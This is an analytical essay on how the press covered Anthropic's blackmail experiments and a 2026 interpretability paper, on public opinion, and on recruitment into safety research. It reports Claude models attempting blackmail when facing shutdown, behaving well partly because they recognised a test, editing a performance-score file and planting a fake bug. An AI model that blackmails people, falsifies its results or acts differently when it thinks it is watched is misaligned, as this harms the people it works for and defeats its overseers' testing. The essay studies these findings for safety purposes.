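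The reply shows that role-play can be dangerous, but the percentages are still not a good guide to how often models would blackmail someone in real use, because a model would rarely discover a secret, face a deadline and have no other options all at once. The tests are good evidence only that these models could blackmail someone without being asked to.

Anthropic was also able to change the behaviour by changing the training. Its researchers tried several kinds of training material and measured how often the model misbehaved afterwards. The first three rows of the table show the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, and the last row shows the rate for blackmail alone.

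| Training material | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaved well | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasoning about values and ethics added | 22% | 3% |
| Good advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories about admirable AI | 65% | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best of the similar scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The stories' success suggests that the objection was partly right about the cause, since a model that picks up bad behaviour from fiction might well pick up better behaviour the same way. Anthropic said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on the test. A perfect score doesn't prove good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail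 rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic also admitted that its checks couldn't yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude.

The Axios column had presented the blackmail as a reason to look inside models. Anthropic says it reduced the blackmail through alignment training, comparing training methods and using behavioural tests to measure whether they worked. OpenAI had dealt with GPT-4o's flattery in much the same way.

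### Two pictures of the same field

Stories about interpretability focus on careful scientists who are gradually working out what a model does. Stories about the blackmail experiments focus on Claude and barely mention the people who designed the test. A student who reads about the rabbit can imagine doing that job, while one who reads about Kyle gets a clearer reason to worry but little idea of what a safety researcher does all day. "60 Minutes" solved this problem by showing a frightening email and having a scientist explain it.

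In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 97 Americans without a background in computing who had read three texts about the dangers of AI: Anthropic's account of the blackmail study, an overview of catastrophic risks, and an article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. Afterwards, the participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. For safety testing, the data were about 37 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't.

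The experiment can't establish that the blackmail study, itself a successful safety test, made people trust safety tests less. Everybody in the group read all three texts, so the blackmail study's separate effect is unknown. The questions about testing also differed before and after the reading, which may account for part of the change. The result about society is firmer because that question stayed the same. The evidence was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the subject of the blackmail study.

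The main part of the experiment tested wording. Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, which either described the systems in human terms or didn't. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both kinds of system, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Words such as "panic" may therefore matter less than critics fear, at least immediately after reading. The researchers didn't rule out an effect from years of such language or test a text about interpretability's successes.

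### What studies of the news measured

Several large studies of AI in the news came out in 2025 and 2026. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered 27 countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team and using overlapping data, looked more closely at six. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the lesson of each article. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined text analysis with interviews of people who work in AI.

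| Study | Sample | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 42,853 articles | January 2022 to October 2024 | Societal risks were the most common, and existential risks came fifth of six categories |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 31,252 articles | January 2022 to October 2024 | Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common |
| Piper and Pearman | 12,924 articles, 8,924 of them about AI | January 2022 to September 2024 | North American articles stressed caution more than those from China, India and the Middle East |
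| Anthis and colleagues | Millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and 57 interviews | 2018 to 2024 | People argued over how developers create AI, whether it resembles a mind, and whether to slow it down |

None of these studies can show whether interpretability or blackmail dominated the image of safety research, because their data end in 2024, after Golden Gate Claude but before the blackmail tests. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues also sort articles by the harm AI might do. An article about researchers trying to prevent a harm would count only toward that harm, so safety research can't appear in the results as a separate subject. For the six-country study, the team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it had selected, partly because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented.

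The studies help put both images in proportion. Up to late 2024, articles about AI risk were typically about society, jobs or people's rights, and the danger that motivates most interpretability researchers was a minor theme. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about misuse by malicious people, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. Most newspaper readers may not have noticed that safety research had a public face.

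Safety researchers also can't take much credit for the cautious tone of American and Canadian coverage. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles on other subjects. Cautionary lessons were 15 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions, but only 5 points more common after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally negative tone.

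### Opinions of AI scientists

Survey evidence gives little sign that interpretability has earned AI research a reputation for care. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a representative panel of American adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents were asked about each group's credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to people like them. AI scientists came out worst overall because of their ratings on prudence, specifically a belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences.

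These opinions didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, according to *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, to which several of the researchers belong. Golden Gate Claude and the circuit papers both appeared in those two years, so any prestige they won doesn't seem to have extended to AI scientists as a group. That is weak evidence about safety researchers, because people who distrust those who build AI might still think well of those who test it. Walter and colleagues also found that people's media habits predicted their opinions of climate science much better than their opinions of AI, which gives some reason to doubt that press coverage of any kind had changed opinions of AI much.

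Other American surveys found unease about AI without a deep political split. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported mixed views of AI and a partisan difference in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. None of these surveys is known to have included questions about whether people had heard of interpretability or what they thought safety researchers do.

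## The J-space paper of July 2026 and the turn to stories about machine minds

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published a paper about words that affect Claude's answers without appearing in them. The researchers examined Claude's internal activity while it read the blackmail scenario, and found signs that it took the scenario for a test. When they removed those signs, Claude sometimes attempted blackmail. That result matters to anyone who relies on behavioural tests, but the headlines were about Claude's thoughts, mind and possible consciousness.

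### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers took each word in Claude's vocabulary and looked for the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say it, either immediately or later on. Each pattern is therefore tied to a word from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces unnamed features that researchers have to interpret afterwards.

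They called the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers from calculus that records how much each output of a calculation changes when somebody changes each input slightly. For each layer of the model, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is the reading of the residual stream at that layer for one word in a text, and h(final) is the reading at the last layer for the same word or any later one. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts, so a pattern that leads to the word "spider" in only one odd sentence nearly vanishes, while a pattern that generally makes the model ready to output "spider" remains. To use the lens, they multiply a reading by J and then apply the model's last step, which gives every word a score.

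Suppose a model has only two numbers in each layer, and in the last layer the first is the score for "ant" and the second is the score for "spider". Suppose also that raising the first number in a middle layer by 1 raises the second number in the last layer by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises the first by 2. If the middle layer's numbers are 3 and 1, the lens converts them to 2 and 6, so "spider" scores higher. An older tool called the logit lens applies the model's last step directly to the middle layer, so it would give "ant" 3 and "spider" 1, which is the wrong way round.

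Each word also has a direction in the middle layer, which is the change there that raises the word's score. In the example, the direction is (2, 0) for "spider" and (0, 2) for "ant", so the reading contains 1.5 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant". Researchers can swap the two amounts, which changes the reading from (3, 1) to (1, 3). "Ant" then scores 6 and "spider" scores 2. A real reading has far more numbers, and the swap changes only the part along these two directions.

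The J-space is the set of readings that researchers can build from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. Its patterns occupy the same numbers as everything else Claude computes, rather than a separate compartment of the model, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in those numbers. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, and little except the next word in the last few layers.

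The lens takes much less computation to use than a sparse autoencoder because it doesn't require training a second network, and its output is a list of words that anyone can read. But it can represent only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". The list also doesn't show how the concepts are related, and the researchers couldn't make sense of some of the lists.

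### What Anthropic claimed about consciousness

The "global workspace" in the title comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that the other systems can read.

In a plain-language post published with the paper, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company distinguished two meanings of consciousness. A thought is access-conscious if its owner can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is the capacity to have experiences, such as feeling pain. Anthropic claimed the J-space appears to support the functions of access consciousness. It said the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, and that it was unclear whether any experiment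 could settle whether it does. The paper takes no position on how the two kinds are related.

The researchers also listed differences between Claude and a brain. The theory holds that signals keep cycling through the brain's workspace, while Claude processes each word in a single pass through its layers. As far as the lens can measure it, Claude's workspace consists almost entirely of words. The researchers also had no evidence that the rest of the model is divided into specialised systems.

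Other measurements fit the analogy better. The researchers blended the names of two countries in varying proportions and fed the blend to Claude as if it were one word. In the early layers, Claude's activity changed smoothly with the proportions. From the layer where the J-space begins, it switched sharply to one country or the other, much as the theory predicts for information entering the workspace.

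Readers can draw an argument for machine consciousness from the paper, though its writers don't make it. The theory holds that a mental state is conscious once the workspace has broadcast it. Someone who accepts this and thinks the missing cycles don't matter can conclude that some of Claude's states are conscious. Both assumptions are open to doubt, since many scientists prefer other theories and the researchers said they didn't know whether the missing cycles mattered.

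### Soccer, spiders and France

The researchers tested whether Claude uses the J-space or whether the J-space only reflects computation done elsewhere. They replaced one word's pattern with another's and checked whether Claude's answers changed.

| What Claude had to do | Swap | Change in the answer | Result of the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | "Soccer" to "rugby" | Soccer became rugby | The new word reached Claude's five likeliest answers in 88% of trials |
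| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | "Spider" to "ant" | 8 became 6 | The matching answer came first for 70% of 50 prompts |
| Give the capital, language, continent and currency of France | "France" to "China" | Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan | The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials |

The soccer result is the least surprising, because the researchers built the lens out of patterns that affect what Claude says. But they also split Claude's full pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% or 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger part outside it.

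The spider result is stronger evidence of hidden reasoning, since "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The "spider" pattern might, however, contain a little of the pattern for "8", so that the swap brings in the answer directly. The researchers compared this swap with swaps of the answers themselves and found that it took effect earlier in the model, before Claude had worked out the number. They also credited earlier researchers who had used the logit lens to redirect answers in a similar way.

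The France experiment tests whether different parts of the model read the same information. The researchers made the same swap for each question, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. Anthropic's post reports only this success. In the larger test, which also used months, animals and number words, the swap worked about 40% of the time, or 53% at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may fail to find Claude's patterns for them. So the evidence for a shared workspace is good for countries and weak for numbers.

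The swaps are good evidence that the J-space plays a part in Claude's answers and isn't just a by-product of training. Anthropic does accept that it arose from training, since nobody designed it and the researchers found it even in a version of the model that hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant.

### Claude without its J-space

The researchers then removed the ten most active word patterns at every point in a text. They kept the patterns for words Claude was likely to say next, to disrupt its reasoning but not its speech.

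With the strongest version of this treatment, Claude's accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. It still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, the treatment did much less harm when Claude could write out its working, which suggests that the written text replaced some of the J-space's function.

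The researchers found the same division with a passage in Spanish. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. Claude had information about the language in both cases, but used the J-space only to name the language or reason about it.

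Two other experiments were bound to attract attention. When the researchers removed the J-space while Claude was describing its own experience, its language became flat and mechanical. Removing it had the same effect when Claude described how a person might feel on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience of any kind, and the result is no evidence that Claude has experiences.

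In the other experiment, the researchers told Claude not to think about something while it copied out a sentence. The forbidden concept often appeared in the J-space anyway, along with "failure" and "damn". Anthropic wrote in its post that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". But the paper calls this interpretation speculative, because the researchers hadn't shown that "damn" was a response to the failure, and the instruction alone might have produced it.

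### The blackmail scenario as a recognised test

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each one 30 times. "Leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" appeared in the J-space as Claude read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared when it read about the shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared near the start, before Claude had written anything.

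The researchers next removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and ran the six versions again.

| | Claude unchanged | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Without the removal, Claude typically began its reasoning by calling the scenario a test of its ethics. With it, Claude treated the shutdown as real, and in 7% of runs it decided that blackmail was its only option. In the other 93%, it still refused to blackmail anyone, usually reasoning that blackmail is wrong. The researchers concluded that recognising the test was only one of the causes of Claude's good behaviour.

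Besides hiding the test, the removal may have made Claude more gullible in general, because words such as "fake" and "experiment" are useful for doubting many things. A gullible model might panic more easily. Even then, the result would be a warning, because it would show that Claude's restraint partly depended on not believing what it read.

Claude's recognition that the scenario was staged was also less secret than the publicity suggested. Anthropic's post says Claude "privately noticed" this, but in 71% of runs Claude wrote it down in its reasoning, where anyone monitoring the text could have read it. The lens detected it earlier and let the researchers remove the recognition to see what happened, which they couldn't have done by reading the text.

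Anthropic had reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on its blackmail test. If a slightly older model behaved well partly because it spotted the test, a perfect score is weaker evidence of good conduct than it looks. To address this, testers could remove the signs of recognition, as the experiment did, and run the test again. This is one of the clearest cases of interpretability helping another safety agenda, behavioural testing, with its work rather than its reputation.

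The paper contains other results that bear on safety. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that stored it. The word "manipulation" appeared in the model's J-space as it typed the false figures. In a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared even on ordinary requests.

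The researchers also tested a new training method on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on Anthropic's written principles. Later, with no interruptions, the model was more honest about having invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Removing the ethical words that the training had put into the J-space raised the score to 0.22. On a test with role-play scenarios, the score for deception fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before the training, so these results don't show that the method works better than ordinary alignment training.

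The researchers declined to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to keep a model safe. Claude continued the Spanish passage without using the J-space, and a model that had practised some form of misbehaviour often enough might also be able to carry it out without the J-space. A worrying word there is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't rule out misbehaviour.

### Ten headlines, none about safety

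Ten news headlines about the paper sort as follows:

- **Thinking (five).** Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Heaven's *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (2026) in MIT Technology Review, Martindale's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (2026) in Tom's Hardware, Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* and Ubergizmo's *Can We See AI Think?* (2026).
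- **A mind or brain (two).** Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026) in a Pakistani newspaper, and Sina's *Anthropic首次窥见AI的“大脑”内部，却发现理解它比想象中困难* (2026), which means that Anthropic has glimpsed the inside of AI's "brain" and found it harder to understand than expected.
- **Consciousness (two).** 智东西's *刚刚，Anthropic发现Claude“长出”意识！谷歌DeepMind科学家点赞* (2026), which announces that Claude has "grown" consciousness and that a Google DeepMind scientist approves, and Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), about a structure resembling the mechanism of human consciousness.
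- **Neither minds nor safety (one).** Bergmann's *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026), on IBM's website.

The collection is small and unsystematic, and some of the articles were more careful than their headlines. Huxiu added a second, sceptical headline questioning whether the research really showed that Claude had an inner world. Martindale used the word "oversight" in the line below the headline. Even so, nine out of ten is lopsided, and a reader who saw only the headlines would not have known that the paper had anything to do with safety.

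Axios covered the J-space paper on the day of its release, 智东西 the next morning in Beijing, and MIT Technology Review and Tom's Hardware later that week. IBM's article followed in August. By then, as Bergmann wrote, both admirers and detractors had often taken Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious "like us".

The journalists' vocabulary was already in Anthropic's post, which refers to Claude's "mind" and "internal thoughts" and says that the J-space lets researchers see what Claude is "thinking but not saying", a phrase close to the headline in Tom's Guide. The company also chose outside commentators who mostly worked on questions about minds. Of the seven people it invited to respond to the paper, two were neuroscientists who had helped to develop the workspace theory, four studied whether AI systems might be conscious or deserve moral consideration, and one, Neel Nanda,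 was an interpretability researcher. None was invited as a specialist in behavioural testing, although the blackmail result concerned that research agenda more than any other.

### What the articles told readers

Axios said near the top of its article that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude "feels or experiences anything", and then that the finding gave "fresh ammunition" to the debate about machine consciousness. Both statements are fair. The first is a good answer to the computer scientist Cal Newport, who devoted a podcast episode to calming people about the paper. A summary of the episode, AI Reality Check's *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?*, calls the Axios coverage sensationalised and faults MIT Technology Review's headline for describing Claude in human terms. The criticism of Axios fits its headline better than its article.

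Heaven gave the fullest account of the limits. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, had tried the lens and found its output mostly mundane but occasionally surprising. He compared it to an X-ray, whereas an auditor wants a device that shows everything, and pointed out that the lens may miss things that are there. Heaven twice reminded readers that Claude is not a person. He also made a small mistake, writing that Anthropic had found the J-space in Claude Opus 4.6, when most of the experiments used Sonnet 4.5.

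For his safety example, Heaven chose a case from the audit of Opus 4.6 in which the model failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one. The words "panic" and "fake" appeared in the J-space at that moment. Claude had also written its plan to pretend in its reasoning, so this vivid case isn't the best example of what the lens adds. Heaven didn't mention the blackmail test, and he described no safety agenda other than interpretability, apart from a brief explanation of written reasoning.

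智东西 was less accurate, and not only in its headline. It reported that Nanda's team had reproduced all the paper's core conclusions on Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic said that Nanda had replicated "some" of the findings. The replication still matters a good deal, because one complaint about Anthropic's earlier work was that nobody outside the company could check it. This time the company released its code and helped set up a public demonstration. *J-Space*, an explainer, reports its own reproduction of a small example and says the paper demonstrates neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

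### Did the consciousness story bury the safety finding?

The sharpest criticism of the coverage appeared in China two days after the release. Huxiu, a business and technology site, republished an essay from a WeChat account, with a note that the views were the author's own. The essay argues that the story about consciousness overshadowed a more important finding, that Claude could recognize a safety test as a test. If a model knows it is sitting an exam, the essay argues, its results may reflect its exam technique more than its values.

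The essay's author blames Anthropic for this, saying that the paper uses the language of consciousness from the title onwards and adds a disclaimer that few readers would take in. The author also says that Anthropic told the story of Claude swearing at itself in detail but said little about the test. The author sees a commercial purpose too, arguing that rival models had become hard to tell apart by their abilities and that an apparent inner life makes a product special in a way no benchmark can refute. A reputation for safety, in the author's view, makes a company look responsible but doesn't make people feel attached to a chatbot.

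The headlines support the essay's claim about emphasis, as does the list of commentators, which the essay doesn't mention. The charge that Anthropic played down the finding is weaker. The blackmail test is the first safety example in both the paper and the post, and the post introduces the result with the word "concerningly". If Anthropic had wanted only to charm its customers, it would have had little reason to announce that its product behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The essay's only evidence about motives is the choice of material.

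The essay also overstates the finding its author wants people to notice. The author writes that Claude began to threaten the executive once the researchers had removed the recognition, but doesn't mention that this happened in only 7% of runs. The author may not have known. The essay describes the paper as short, while Bergmann calls it "book-length", so the author had probably read the post rather than the paper. In the post, Anthropic wrote only that Claude threatened blackmail "some of the time". If Anthropic had included the figure there, readers could have judged for themselves how worried to be.

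It is also unclear whether the safety finding would have received more attention alone. Tests that models can recognise are a technical subject, and general news outlets may have covered the paper only because of the talk of hidden thoughts. The essay's author, for example, used interest in Claude's inner life to lead readers to the problem with safety tests. The essay did more than Heaven's article to explain another safety agenda, though its message was that behavioural testing might not work.

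### The charge of mystification

Stories about machine minds appeared before the J-space paper. In February 2026, The New Yorker published a profile of Anthropic that centred on interpretability. The objection to such pieces is that they mystify ordinary computation by using words such as "mind" to describe a program that multiplies and adds numbers.

Heaven made a similar objection about the J-space in an interview for MIT Technology Review's newsletter, The Algorithm. He said that large language models "are not brains", and that talking as if they were can lead people to expect abilities and behaviour that the models don't have. He thought the "mythmaking" drew on the fact that nobody fully understands the models, and that it was typical of Anthropic to present itself as both the builder of a mysterious technology and the company that would explain it. But he could see why people used words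 such as "think", because nobody has good alternatives, and his own headline described Claude as puzzling over concepts.

Asked by the newsletter about the comparison with the brain, Anthropic said that the analogy had helped its researchers design experiments and make "non-obvious" predictions that turned out to be true, and that the company didn't mean to claim "a perfect correspondence". This is a convincing defence of the research, because the theory suggested looking for information that many parts of the model can read, and the France experiment found some. It is a weaker defence of the publicity, because an analogy can guide an experiment without appearing in the announcement.

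Most of the results are easy to report without referring to minds. When researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changes from 8 to 6. Readers can understand from this plain description that the model calculated an intermediate step. "Claude was thinking of a spider" is shorter and more memorable, but it can lead readers to wonder whether Claude has experiences, which the experiment can't determine.

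It is unclear how much harm the more memorable version does. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI systems in human terms made little measurable difference to readers' opinions immediately after reading. But the experiment didn't test claims about consciousness, which go further than an occasional "think" or "decide". The response to the J-space paper suggests that many readers took such a claim from it.

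The consciousness framing also reached people who seldom read about interpretability. The law firm Paul, Weiss devoted an AI podcast episode, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, to the paper. The hosts, Forrest and Caravello, promised to explore what the discovery could mean for interpretability and AI safety, and listed Anthropic's paper and Bergmann's article as sources. Lawyers who chose the episode for its title would at least have come across the safety research, and some of them advise the companies and officials who decide how to test AI systems.

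## Whether the coverage brought people into safety research

Nobody is known to have counted how many people took up AI safety because of a news story about interpretability. The fullest account of why newcomers choose the field comes from Neel Nanda, who had supervised about 50 of them by mid-2025. He discussed it at length that July with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. He thought mechanistic interpretability attracted too many people compared with other safety work.

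### "An enormous nerd snipe"

A nerd snipe is a problem so absorbing that technically minded people can't leave it alone. Nanda called mechanistic interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe" because it offers to make sense of "incredibly confusing alien brains that are reshaping our world".

He also gave some credit to marketing. He thought most AI safety researchers were bad at it, while he and several others in interpretability were fairly good. Control research could be presented as a battle of wits with a superhuman schemer, but researchers had rarely tried. Interpretability was also accessible to beginners, who could run experiments on free online computers and follow better tutorials than existed for newer agendas such as control.

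Wiblin, who hosted the interview, wrote in a summary that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years and was "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". He attributed its popularity to the romance of alien minds, better teaching material and low computing needs. Nanda was more careful. He wanted more talented people in every safety agenda, including his own, but thought that newcomers with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected one.

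Press coverage isn't among the three reasons. Nanda discussed publicity mostly to explain why people expected too much of the research. They saw Golden Gate Claude and didn't ask whether a written instruction would have worked as well. He suspected it wouldn't quite have. But he also said that the excitement, which came partly from skilful presentation, had attracted "lots of people who otherwise wouldn't be doing safety work", perhaps including himself.

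That claim of spillover comes from somebody well placed to judge, but it is still an impression. His own case doesn't suggest that press coverage draws people in either. He had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes, which he found depressing. Then, in about 2020 or 2021, he came across Chris Olah's research on image models. This was years before the features paper or Golden Gate Claude.

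### Four explanations for the same rise

If applications to work on interpretability doubled in a year, at least four things could be responsible. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | When applications should rise | Where they should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | In the weeks or months after a famous result | In interpretability first, and among people with no earlier link to AI safety |
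| Good courses and mentors | When a course opens or a mentor takes more people | In whichever agendas the teachers cover |
| Low cost of entry | Gradually, as free tools and small models improve | Among students and others outside AI companies, in any agenda that is cheap to start |
| Well-paid jobs | When companies hire more people or raise pay | In every agenda that companies hire for, especially among engineers |

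These causes are hard to separate because one person may respond to all four. A student might hear about Golden Gate Claude on a podcast, work through a free tutorial, find a mentor and take a job at Anthropic. The causes also reinforce one another. Anthropic ended its Golden Gate paper with a recruitment notice, so publicity for the research also advertised the jobs.

Courses came first, which counts in their favour. ARENA, a training programme for engineers who want to work on AI safety, was already teaching mechanistic interpretability in its second run, in May and June 2023, some months before the features paper. Its later attendance can't show whether demand rose, because it teaches small groups and might have taken the same number even if many more people had applied. It had 29 participants in early 2026 and 26 that summer.

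Monthly counts of applications for each research agenda would be a much better test. An increase in interpretability applications in June 2024, with no matching increase for behavioural testing, would point to Golden Gate Claude as the cause. No programme is known to have published such counts.

No known survey of safety researchers or trainees asks whether media coverage brought them into the field. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers with experienced safety researchers for about three months, surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS says the survey covered current jobs, funding, publications and how the fellowship had helped. MATS also asks applicants about their motivation, so it may have some relevant answers that it has not published.

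MATS has published what fellows said they would have done without the programme. In the winter of 2023–24, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own, 13% alignment research with a mentor, 21% a technology job unrelated to alignment, and 13% classes. Many of them had therefore chosen the field before MATS accepted them, so a count of new fellows would record their interest only after a delay.

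### What MATS's numbers can and can't show

At first glance, MATS's figures suggest that the press coverage had an effect. MATS reported that in its summer 2023 cohort, before the features paper, about a fifth of final projects were on mechanistic interpretability and a third were on evaluations and demonstrations. In the next cohort, that winter, 37% of the fellows' talks were on mechanistic interpretability, and 52% were on interpretability of any kind.

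But applicants' interests don't determine these shares. MATS chooses the mentors first, and the mentors then choose fellows to work on their own research. If MATS picks more interpretability mentors, more fellows work on interpretability, whether or not anyone has read about it in the press. With about 60 fellows in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, MATS worried that it might "unintentionally steer" the make-up of the whole field.

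After the winter cohort, MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to give more places to evaluations, control and scalable oversight. By its count, 44% of the winter cohort's research had been on interpretability, and it aimed for 35% in the summer of 2024. Interpretability was still the area that most interested both applicants and would-be mentors, so a fall in its share of fellows would not have been evidence that it had become less popular.

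Applications to MATS rose about fivefold, from 429 for that winter cohort to 2,203 for the summer of 2026, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. By then it also had tracks for policy, technical governance and computing infrastructure, and it offered 126 places, about twice as many as before. Some of the rise must reflect a larger and better-known programme. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,683 chose the empirical track, but that track includes interpretability, behavioural testing and control, so the figure doesn't show which of these fields they wanted to work in.

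The final stage gives a closer look. There, 804 remaining candidates applied to individual research groups, which MATS calls streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams by subject:

| Subject | Streams | Applied to at least one | Ranked by at least one | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 | 6.8% |
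| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 | 9.4% |

The number of applicants per stream is a misleading measure of popularity, because each person counts only once per subject, which lowers the maximum for subjects with more streams. Interpretability had about 76 applicants per stream, evaluations 64, and control and oversight 48. Even if all 804 candidates had applied to evaluations and to control and oversight, those figures would have risen only to 73 and 62, still below interpretability's 76.

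The table does show that three-quarters of the final candidates applied to an interpretability stream, and even more applied to evaluations and to control and oversight, so most of them must have applied in at least two of these subjects. People who had learned from a news story to equate safety research with looking inside models would not apply so widely. This is weak evidence that the coverage didn't narrow people's view of the field, at least among the final candidates, who had presumably learnt a good deal about it by then.

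The table also slightly supports Nanda's view that interpretability is oversubscribed, since interpretability candidates had the lowest chance of being ranked. But the differences are small, and one stream counts under both interpretability and oversight. MATS left out Nanda's own stream, which selects people separately, and including it could change the result if it is especially popular.

None of these figures can reflect the J-space coverage. MATS (2026) produced the analysis in May, two months before that paper came out.

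### Would the same people have worked on something else?

Nanda thought people in AI safety were too quick to treat researchers as interchangeable. He expected he would be much less effective in another agenda, because he likes quick results and finds the problems of interpretability beautiful. Wiblin was less sure, and asked whether people of 19 or 20 really differ much in their suitability for interpretability, control or oversight. Nanda replied that he had no controlled data, but that the differences seemed large among the very best newcomers.

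The effect on other safety agendas depends on whether the people drawn to interpretability would otherwise have worked on one of them. If so, every good recruit who chooses interpretability because it is famous is a loss to some more neglected agenda. If many of them would otherwise not be working on safety at all, the other agendas lose little.

MATS's selection data offer some evidence for Nanda's side. Using about 325 applicants per subject, the analysts estimated how much each skill raised the odds that a stream would rank someone. A score in mathematics one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds by about 3.2 in interpretability, 1.2 in control and oversight, and 0.9 in evaluations. Interpretability mentors were apparently choosing different people. (The analysts' written summary describes control and oversight as strongly averse to mathematics, but their own coefficient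 is slightly positive.)

This fits Charbel-Raphaël's recollection of taking up interpretability partly to reuse a background in mathematics. It fits less well with Nanda's advice that newcomers need only basic mathematics, mainly linear algebra, though they may need little to start and much more to beat several hundred other applicants. The estimates also describe whom mentors prefer, which isn't quite the same as who would do good work elsewhere.

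### Fifty jobs, or a couple of hundred people

Counts of working researchers are hard to compare because each uses its own definition. In April 2024, a month before Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic had 17 of them and had hired ten people during 2023. So its team was growing fast before Golden Gate Claude, the most famous demonstration, and most of that growth came before the features paper too.

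In July 2025 Nanda estimated the size of the field at "a couple of hundred people". That looks like a fourfold increase in 15 months, but he didn't say he was counting only full-time jobs. Students, academics and independent researchers could account for much of the difference.

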